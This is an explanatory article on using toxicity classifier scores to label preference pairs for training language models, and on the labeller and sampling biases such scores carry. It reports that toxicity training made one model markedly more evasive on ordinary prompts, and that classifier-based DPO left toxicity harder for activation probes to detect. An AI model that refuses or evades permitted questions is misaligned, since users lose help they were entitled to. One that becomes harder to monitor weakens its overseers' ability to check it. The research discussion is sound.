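# Toxicity scores as preference labels, and the bias they can pass to reward models

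## What a toxicity score is and how it becomes a preference label

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely people are to find it toxic. News sites and forums began using these classifiers in the late 2010s to sort reader comments. Developers of language models have since used them in training. They generate several responses to one prompt, score each with the classifier, and train a model to favour the response with the lowest score over the one with the highest. This is cheap because nobody has to be paid to read the responses, but the trained model can learn the classifier's mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much that matters and what to do about it.

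"Toxic" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Most tools follow the definition of Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse. Under the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. Because this definition concerns a comment's effect on a conversation, a good toxicity classifier would give a low score to a courteous response full of dangerous medical advice.

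### From comments to a score

Jigsaw's best-known classifier grew out of a project with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The project's paper, *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), shows how to build one. The researchers wanted to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. There were far too many to read, so they had people label a small part and trained a model to predict how people would label the rest.

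In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks, which leaves a model very few examples to learn from. The team therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. Of those, 16.9% were attacks. This selection deliberately gave the finished collection a much higher share of attacks than Wikipedia itself.

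Paid crowd workers then judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. At least ten people labelled every comment. Workers had to pass a ten-question test first, and the team removed anyone who scored below 70%. Even so, agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Ten answers have to become one label before training can start. Suppose seven of ten workers call a comment an attack. A majority vote turns this into a plain "attack", or 1. The alternative is to keep the fraction, 0.7. Training then adjusts the model so that its score $s$ comes close to the label $t$, by lowering the cross-entropy:

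$$-\big[\,t\log s+(1-t)\log(1-s)\,\big]$$

This quantity is smallest when the score equals the label, whether the label is 1 or 0.7. What the score means therefore depends on how the annotators' answers were combined. A classifier trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most annotators would call the comment an attack, while one trained on fractions estimates the share of annotators who would. Wulczyn and colleagues found that training on fractions gave better classifiers, even for predicting the majority vote.

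Their best model used only short runs of characters in the comment, without the author's history or the surrounding discussion. Given a randomly chosen attack and a randomly chosen harmless comment, it scored the attack higher about 97% of the time. In the team's own comparison, it was as good as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers.

The score doesn't measure severity under either meaning. A comment that all ten annotators agree is a little rude gets a label of 1, while a veiled threat that only five of them recognise gets 0.5.

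Jigsaw later repeated the exercise on a larger scale with Civil Comments, about 1.8 million comments that readers had posted on news sites. The comments came from a commenting plug-in that ran on roughly 50 English-language sites between 2015 and 2017 (Hugging Face, *Civil Comments*, 2020). Raters labelled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic" (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019). Between three and ten people rated a typical comment, though some comments had far more raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. The published label is again the fraction of annotators who found the comment toxic. About 8% of the comments count as toxic.

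### Perspective, Detoxify and guard models

Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free online service that scores comments sent in by websites. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, describes the score as a measure of how similar a comment is to comments that people had called toxic, and reports that the training data contained hundreds of thousands of labelled comments. The first test was at The New York Times, where moderators read an average of 11,000 comments a day and could keep comments open on only about a tenth of articles. The Times later tripled the number of articles open to comments, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, which also reports that Perspective has over 1,000 partners and is used almost two billion times a day.

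The model behind the service changed over the years. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained a version on 38 million labelled records in many languages, with English heavily over-represented. It takes in text byte by byte, so it has no fixed vocabulary for misspellings and emoji to defeat. For toxicity it still returns a single value from 0 to 1. Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, explains that value with the comment "You are an idiot": a score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic. (Critics reject that reading of the number.)

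Academics adopted the service almost as widely as publishers did. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter language models' training text in 29. Jigsaw's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers no help with moving to a replacement.

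The obvious replacement is Detoxify, which anyone can download and run. Laura Hanu built it at the company Unitary. *Detoxify* lists three versions, each trained on data from a public competition that Jigsaw ran. The "original" version was trained on Wikipedia comments, the "unbiased" version on Civil Comments, and the "multilingual" version on both, in seven languages. Detoxify therefore runs without Jigsaw's servers but still depends on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and on the people who labelled Jigsaw's comments.

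Guard models are language models that take a written policy and a text, and return a verdict on the text under that policy. Traditional classifiers, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, are never given the policy. They have to infer the rule from thousands of texts that people sorted according to it, so changing the rule means retraining. With a guard model, the developer can edit the policy instead. Some guard models also return a score. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), for instance, tested one small guard model by supplying the full policy, asking about ten types of harm one at a time, and flagging a post if any of the ten scores reached 0.5. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. It also says that its guard model takes more time and computing power, which matters to anyone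 scoring five or 25 responses to each of 10,000 prompts.

### Picking the pair

Modern language models go through a stage of training on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". A toxicity classifier can assign these labels on its own. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a simple method. They prompted a small language model with 10,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments, sampled five responses to each, and scored the responses with Detoxify's classifier. For each comment, the response with the lowest toxicity score became the chosen one and the response with the highest became the rejected one.

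Extreme-pair selection, which pairs the responses at the two ends of the ranking, is common well beyond toxicity. *DCRM* (2025), a paper about how to judge the quality of pairs, describes it as the conventional method when a reward model supplies the scores. The same procedure can be applied to responses that people wrote, such as replies to the same forum post.

Here is an invented case, with invented scores. The prompt is: "Our library is going to close on Sundays. What do you think?"

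| | Candidate response | Toxicity score | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | That's a pity for people who work on Saturdays. | 0.024 | Dropped |
| B | It may save money, though I'd miss it. | 0.022 | Dropped |
| C | I'd ask the council for the visitor numbers. | 0.020 | Chosen |
| D | Sunday was always the quiet day at mine. | 0.027 | Dropped |
| E | That seems a poor decision for families. | 0.030 | Rejected |

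None of these responses would make anyone leave a discussion. The procedure still labels C as preferred because it has the lowest score, and E as rejected because it has the highest. It then discards A, B and D, so training uses only one of the ten pairs that the five responses could form.

The scores are dropped too. In Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training tool, a training example contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no field for a score. Suppose that for another prompt the best response scores 0.02 and the worst, a string of insults, scores 0.95. That pair goes into the file in the same form as C and E.

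A developer can avoid this by checking the gap between scores before discarding the scores. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a stricter variant with Perspective scores. It draws 25 responses per prompt from a model and 25 from a detoxified version of that model. The least toxic detoxified response becomes the chosen one if it scores no more than 0.5, and the rejected response must score more than 0.3 higher. This rule would exclude the pair of C and E, which are 0.01 apart. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) has a similar rule for pairs scored by a language-model judge (a language model asked to rate responses). Higher scores are better there, so the highest-scoring response is the chosen one. A safety pair needs a gap of at least 1 point and a helpfulness pair at least 2. The developers also excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other,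 so that the model would not simply learn a preference about length. Wehner and Fritz describe no minimum gap.

### What the training formulas keep

There are two common ways to train on preference pairs. One is to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a number for how preferable it is, and then to train the language model to earn high numbers. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two such numbers into the probability that one response beats the other. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on training language models, gives it in this form (with slightly different symbols):

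$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y_c)}}{e^{\,r(x,y_c)}+e^{\,r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that the chosen response is preferred is 0.5 if both responses have the same reward, and about 0.88 if the chosen response's reward is higher by 2.

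Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$ over all pairs. If the reward model starts by giving the same reward to all four responses in the library pair (toxicity scores 0.02 and 0.03) and the insult pair (0.02 and 0.95), the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69, for each pair, and the push to widen the gap in reward is equally strong for both. The push weakens as the model learns to rank a pair correctly, but its strength depends on the learned rewards. The toxicity scores don't appear in the formula and only determine which response is $y_c$ and which is $y_r$.

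The other way is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the same goal as the longer route: find a model that earns high rewards without drifting too far from the model it started as. Lambert shows that this problem has an exact solution, and that one can turn the solution around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

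$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In this equation $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the best possible model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible response. Fortunately it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry takes the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss:

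$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_c)-\beta\log\rho(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a response under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the model in training, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$.

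At the first step $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta=0.1$, the value Wehner and Fritz used. The drop is the same whether the rejected response was an insult or a remark about families.

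The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so Lambert points out that it can fall even if the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Hugging Face notes that in practice, DPO usually works more by making rejected responses less likely than by making chosen ones more likely. For the library pair, that mainly means making the model less likely to say "That seems a poor decision for families."

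One such pair has little effect on a model. Over thousands of pairs, the effects would cancel out if the classifier's small score differences were random, but would add up if the differences consistently leaned one way. The formulas don't distinguish random differences from consistent ones.

### Where people's judgement enters

In standard preference training, people read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Their choice is used directly as the label for that pair. They know what the user asked, and they can weigh tone against usefulness or honesty.

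With a classifier, human judgement enters earlier, when raters label the comments used to train it. Those raters judged one comment at a time, and they were asked whether it was an attack, or likely to drive someone out of a discussion, rather than which of two responses was better. The comments came from Wikipedia editors and newspaper readers, not from a language model answering a prompt.

Ranking by classifier uses these older ratings in place of a direct comparison. No one decided that C was a better thing to say about the library than E. Someone who saw both might well have picked E, which at least answers the question, or called it a tie. The classifier generalized from comments that other people had rated for another purpose, and the pair records the result as a preference.

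With a guard model, some of the judgement is in a written policy that a developer can read and change. Labelled examples still matter, since OpenAI modelled gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool that it trained by rewarding matches with human experts' judgements. But if a guard model's scores decide which response is preferred and which is rejected, no person compares the two.

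## The case for ranking responses with a toxicity classifier

The first argument for ranking responses with a classifier is that people have to read far less. At 20 seconds each, one person would need about seven working weeks to judge the 50,000 responses in Wehner and Fritz's experiment, reading abuse and the replies to it throughout. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, list this human effort among the limitations of training on human feedback. They used a language-model judge with 13 billion parameters instead, which took 12 hours on four data-centre GPUs to label the responses. Detoxify uses a much smaller model and needs less computation. People had to read abuse to label the Wikipedia and Civil Comments collections, but only once, and developers can reuse their work for any number of prompts.

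A classifier is also consistent. Wulczyn and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately about what counts as an attack, but a fixed copy of a classifier always gives the same text the same score, so another team can rebuild the same pairs from the same responses. A fixed classifier also repeats its mistakes. A model that anyone can download has this consistency, but an online service may not. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) warns that Perspective's scores can change over time. The researchers repeated their comparison with a downloadable classifier and got the same relative results.

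Some supporters think the classifier's mistakes matter less than one might expect. *Optimus* (2025), which proposes a way to keep chatbots from becoming toxic during fine-tuning, argues that DPO works even with a limited or biased set of toxic samples from an imperfect classifier. The reasoning is that DPO learns the general preference behind the pairs and doesn't just memorise them. That is plausible for a classifier that misses a lot of toxic text, because the examples it does catch still teach the right preference. It is less convincing for a classifier that consistently marks down something harmless, such as a dialect, because DPO can learn that general pattern just as well.

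### A direct test on a small model

Wehner and Fritz directly tested extreme-pair selection with a toxicity classifier, as a baseline in a study of whether probes can still be trusted after being used to train a model. A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes, instead of on the finished text.

They used the version of Google's small Gemma-3-1B model that had no alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gave a toxic response. In every prompt, they told the model to respond to a comment from Civil Comments that had a toxicity label of at least 0.5. They used Detoxify's scores to create 10,000 pairs and trained with DPO on 70% of them.

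Two other versions of the experiment ranked the responses with probes, one using a single probe and the other averaging ten. Each probe was trained on 500 of the model's responses, which Detoxify's classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic.

The researchers then gave each trained model 100 new toxic comments and counted the responses that the same Detoxify classifier scored at 0.5 or higher. They also tested how well probes could still detect toxic responses from the model's activations. The last two columns below give the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one, first for probes not used in training and then for probes trained from scratch on the new model.

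| What ranked the responses | Toxic share after training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify's classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The toxic share was 0.23 before training, so training on the classifier's pairs roughly halved it. The model still predicted text about as well in general. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was about 37 on Wikipedia articles for all three versions, and it rose from 39 to 41 on toxic comments.

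If each prompt got one response, 0.23 and 0.11 correspond to 23 and 11 responses. If the two sets are also treated as independent, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 22 percentage points, so the drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The classifier beat the probes by only three or four responses, too few to show that it is better. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with only one random seed and describe the results as noisy. The same classifier was also used to pick the pairs, train the probes and grade the results, so the experiment shows that the model learned to write responses this classifier scores low, but not whether people would find them less toxic.

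The probe columns show that, surprisingly, training on the classifier's labels left toxicity harder to detect from the model's activations than training on the probes' own labels did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on probe labels favors keeping the internal features that the probes rely on. They can't tell whether the models stopped representing toxic content or merely stopped writing it. This may be a hidden drawback of using a text classifier for developers who want to monitor a model's activations.

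### Larger models and other graders

Other experiments found large drops in measured toxicity. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via the Diversity of Toxic Samples*, built their training data with two classifiers, Perspective and Meta's guard model Llama Guard 2. They used prompts covering 11 kinds of harm to elicit toxic continuations from a model, and collected safe ones without such prompts. Each continuation got its Perspective score, plus 0.5 if Llama Guard 2 classified it as unsafe. The team kept safe continuations that scored at most 0.1 in total and toxic ones that scored at least 0.5.

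They tested five models on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to measure how often a model's continuations are toxic. Their baseline, ordinary DPO, cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 23.1% to 2.6% in GPT-2 Large and from 21.6% to 12.7% in Llama-3-8B, as measured by Perspective. The falls were smaller when measured by Llama Guard 2, from 20.3% to 9.0% in GPT-2 Large and from 17.3% to 13.4% in Llama-3-8B. The team's own method compares each safe continuation with several toxic ones and penalises the most toxic more heavily. It reduced Llama-3-8B's share to 0.3% by Perspective and 3.8% by Llama Guard 2, with almost no loss of variety in wording. The agreement between two quite different graders is encouraging, though both had helped to select the training data.

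Reducing toxicity can make answers less useful. Kim and Lee trained a version of Llama 2 with DPO on their judge's labels and tested it on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Toxic responses, as graded by GPT-4, fell from 4.7% to 0.1%, but evasive ones such as "I don't know" rose from 35.1% to 56.0%. In ordinary conversations, where almost no responses had been toxic before the training, evasive responses rose from 9.4% to 23.7% and coherent ones fell from 91.3% to 81.5%. Their modified training method, which adds deliberately toxic responses as a third kind of example, kept evasive responses to 33.9% on the provocative conversations, with 1.2% toxic. A toxicity classifier could encourage evasiveness as their judge did, because "I don't know" is about as safe as a response can be.

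Training on classifier scores is older than DPO. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) used a toxicity classifier's output as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write responses that score higher. A penalty for drifting from the original model preserved its fluency. Unlike training on preference pairs, reinforcement learning uses the size of the score as well as the ranking. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used one minus the Perspective score as the reward. Scoring after every sentence showed which sentences raised the toxicity, and it led to lower toxicity in fewer training steps than scoring the whole response once. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) compared several detoxification methods and found that those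 based on reinforcement learning generally gave the lowest toxicity. More recently, *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) took its reward from one toxicity detector and graded the results with another, which avoids the circularity in Wehner and Fritz's test.

### What DPO changes inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. Much of the updating happens in what are known as MLP blocks, each made up of thousands of neurons. Leaving out some details, a block adds this sum to the hidden state $h$:

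$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot h)$$

Each neuron $i$ has two fixed lists of numbers, $k_i$ and $v_i$. The better $h$ matches $k_i$, the larger the neuron's activation $m_i$. The function $f$ turns most negative inputs into values near zero. The neuron then adds $v_i$ to the hidden state in proportion to $m_i$, which makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely.

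Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used this picture to study GPT-2 medium, an older and smaller model, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a toxicity probe on Jigsaw's labelled comments and looked for neurons whose $v_i$ pointed the same way as the probe. Several of these neurons made swearwords and insults more likely.

The team then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The chosen response was GPT-2's normal continuation. For the rejected response, they used the probe to push the model towards toxic text as it wrote. The study is evidence about toxicity pairs in general, because these pairs didn't come from ranking several samples. On 1,199 prompts selected to provoke toxic output, the model's Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

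Yet DPO had hardly changed the model's weights, and the toxic neurons had almost the same $k_i$ and $v_i$ as before. Small changes spread over the earlier layers had moved the hidden state so that it no longer matched the toxic neurons' detectors, and those neurons stayed inactive. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied $k_i$ by ten in only seven of them. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency.

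Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that lowering the activations of toxic neurons accounted for only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. They trained four models on the same pairs and scored them with Detoxify. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. They then set only the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations, which lowered the score only to 0.488. Across the four models, such neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

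Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from tiny shifts in neurons throughout the model. In each model, between 52% and 58% of neurons shifted in ways that reduced toxicity and the rest shifted in ways that increased it, for a net reduction. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity pointed away from toxic language and became more active. When the researchers copied only the toxicity-reducing shifts into the original models, toxicity fell about as much as with DPO, and clearly more in two models.

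These results help explain why training on toxicity pairs can work without ruining a model, because it needs only slight changes almost everywhere in the model. They also show that the change is shallow. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same criticism of DPO, which changes how likely the model is to produce a response without erasing the information it stores about toxic text. The paper's method uses the same kind of pairs but trains the model to remove the difference between toxic and harmless text from its internal features.

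Yang and colleagues also showed that toxicity can be reduced without preference pairs. They adjusted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, using a toxicity probe to decide the direction. This equalled or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, but the match with real Wikipedia text was somewhat poorer. The method doesn't require ranking responses, but the probe still depended on the judgments of the people who labelled Jigsaw's comments.

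### Carrying over to other languages

Training on English pairs can also make a model less toxic in languages for which the developer has no training data. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several multilingual models on Lee and colleagues' English pairs and tested them in 17 languages. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and measured the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5. Averaged over the languages, this share fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in the small model mGPT and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in them.

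This happens because the languages share neurons. Li and colleagues found that 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons promoted toxic words in several languages and responded to toxic prompts in many of them. Manually reducing the activity of these neurons lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Training in English had also reduced their activity.

This works better in languages that the model represents similarly to English. The researchers measured that similarity by how often they could find a sentence's English translation using only the model's internal representations. The more often they could, the more toxicity tended to fall, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. As a side effect, perplexity rose in all the models, and the larger ones repeated themselves more.

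In a later, less encouraging experiment, *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on 300 neutral sentences in one language and measured toxicity in others. When two of the models were trained on English, the benefit transferred poorly to Chinese and Hindi. In one model, training on Spanish cut average toxicity from 23 to about 13, while training on Hindi or Chinese raised it. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because the later one used far fewer examples and no rejected responses. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses may be what transfers across languages.

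*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) concludes that preference training can transfer between languages, but that the quality of the transfer depends on how well the model aligns the two languages and how much text each language has. The benefit is thus likely to be smallest where developers most need it. Li and colleagues could test only languages that Perspective covers, and they did not examine insults specific to one culture, which a model would be least likely to learn from English pairs.

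### Human votes as the alternative

Supporters of classifier labels can argue that people don't reliably vote for the less toxic response when they compare responses directly, which is the alternative critics often want. The best evidence is in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), in which Movva, Milli and colleagues examined seven widely used preference datasets. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two responses in a pair, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much it changed a response's chance of winning, controlling for length.

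One dataset came from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in the dataset. Voters also penalized justified refusals. When the researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found answers that had correctly refused a toxic request, often next to an answer with unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

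A reward model can learn this preference. Movva and colleagues trained one on the LMArena votes, and it scored 8.9% on a safety test where random guessing would score 25%, so it systematically preferred the wrong answers. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other abilities.

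Votes on human-written replies have biases too. In a dataset built from Reddit, informal language and slang raised a reply's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, and a witty one-liner in place of advice raised it by 3. A developer who wants a polite assistant might well prefer a toxicity classifier's ranking to one based on Reddit votes.

But people don't always favour the more toxic answer. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset whose annotators were asked to prefer helpful and harmless responses, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 14 points. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found that people were more likely to reject the more toxic responses in the preference data it analysed, though the toxicity of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. Which responses people prefer depends on who the annotators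 are and what they think they are judging, and a developer can partly control this by choosing and instructing them.

A toxicity classifier alone would not have repaired the LMArena data either. It might have caught the abusive answers, but a polite answer to an illegal request can get as low a toxicity score as a polite refusal. Movva and colleagues' repair worked because they had identified what was wrong with a particular group of votes, and it left the other human judgements in place.

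## The case that the score repeats the bias of its labellers and training data

Critics of classifier ranking answer that a toxicity score also depends on human judgments, made by labellers whom the developer didn't choose and usually knows nothing about. People disagree about which texts are toxic, partly because of who they are, what they believe and what instructions they received, so different labellers would have produced different labels. The training data also contain far more abuse about some groups than about others, and words that merely name those groups appear mostly in toxic examples. A classifier learns both patterns from its labels and applies them to every response it scores.

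Annotator bias is the skew in the labels, and sampling bias is the false link between a word and toxicity. People often confuse them because both give harmless texts high scores. Sampling bias can arise even when every label is correct, and a developer can reduce it by adding better-chosen texts. Adding texts does not reduce annotator bias if the same people label them in the same way.

### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

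Researchers at Jigsaw found sampling bias in their own classifier for Wikipedia discussion comments. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

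About 9.6% of the team's test comments were toxic. If the training comments had a similar share, toxic comments containing "gay" made up about 0.29% of the training data (3% of 9.6%). Since 0.5% of all training comments contained the word, more than half of those were toxic. By the same calculation, about 11% of comments containing "black" were toxic, close to the average for all comments. A classifier trained on this data can lower its training loss by treating "gay" itself as a sign of toxicity, even if every comment is labelled correctly.

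Wulczyn and colleagues added extra comments by blocked users to the Wikipedia collection, which probably made the bias worse. In their random sample, only 0.9% of comments were attacks. If only 0.9% of comments were toxic, and toxic and harmless comments each used the word "gay" as often as they do in Dixon and colleagues' data, only about one in ten comments with the word would be toxic.

An ordinary test set reveals little of the problem because few of its comments mention any one group. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]", and filled them with many identity terms to produce 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Two sentences from the same template differ only in the identity term, so any difference in their scores must come from that term.

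To sum up the unevenness in one number, they compared false-positive rates. $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the share of all harmless template sentences that the classifier wrongly flags, and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ is the same share among sentences with the term $t$. The measure adds up the gaps:

$$\sum_t \left|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t\right|$$

It is zero if the classifier makes this mistake equally often for every group.

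The paper also explains how a classifier can rank comments well within each group but badly across groups. In an invented example, a classifier gives inflated scores to every comment containing the word "short". Among those comments, it still ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 93% of the time, and it does equally well among comments containing "tall" or "average". When the three sets are mixed, the figure drops to 79%, because harmless comments about short people now outrank toxic comments about everyone else. Ranking candidate responses resembles the mixed case, since one response may name a group while another doesn't.

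To correct the imbalance, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms, enough to bring the toxic share for each term into line with that of the whole collection. They balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed the added passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 of them found that 99.5% were.

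The measure of unevenness fell 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages didn't help (77.7), so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not just from having more data. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary comments. Most of the unevenness remained, though, and the method works only for terms that somebody has thought to list.

### Tweets in African American English

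African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar, vocabulary and, on social media, spellings. A classifier can rate AAE as more toxic even when the text doesn't name any group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, which scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. To AAE speakers, the two sentences mean the same thing and are equally harmless.

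The researchers studied two collections of tweets often used to train hate-speech classifiers, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had learned which words are typical of neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely labellers were to have called it "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

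Classifiers trained on these labels wrongly flagged AAE tweets more often than tweets in English more typical of white Americans. Among tweets that labellers had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the other group. For the "abusive" label in the larger collection, the figures were 26% and 4.5%. The first classifier was still more accurate on AAE tweets overall, at 94% against 88%. Inoffensive AAE tweets were so rare in that collection that getting nearly half of them wrong barely affected the total.

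That rarity points to sampling bias, because the smaller collection's creators found their tweets by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech terms. Some of those terms are common in everyday AAE. The correlation of 0.42 therefore reflects both how labellers judged AAE and which AAE tweets they saw, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of tweets, which differed in their methods and labellers. They ran each classifier on tweets by users who mostly wrote AAE and users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The last column below shows how many times as often the classifier gave the label to the AAE users' tweets as to the other group's.

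| How the tweets were found | Who labelled them | Label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hateful terms and phrases | The researchers | Sexism | 1.7 |
| The same search | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.0 |
| Hatebase terms | US crowd workers | Offensive | 2.7 |
| Ten keywords and phrases | The researchers | Harassment | 1.4 |
| Random tweets, plus negative ones with Hatebase terms | Crowd workers | Abusive | 2.2 |

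The label "racism" was an exception. One classifier gave it to AAE tweets half as often and another equally often, though both rarely used it. Davidson and colleagues think the bias came from both the sampling and the labellers. Keyword searches can over-sample a community whose everyday vocabulary overlaps with the keywords. The labellers may also hold common prejudices, and the activists' labels led to as large a gap in "sexism" as the researchers' own.

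### What changes when labellers know the dialect

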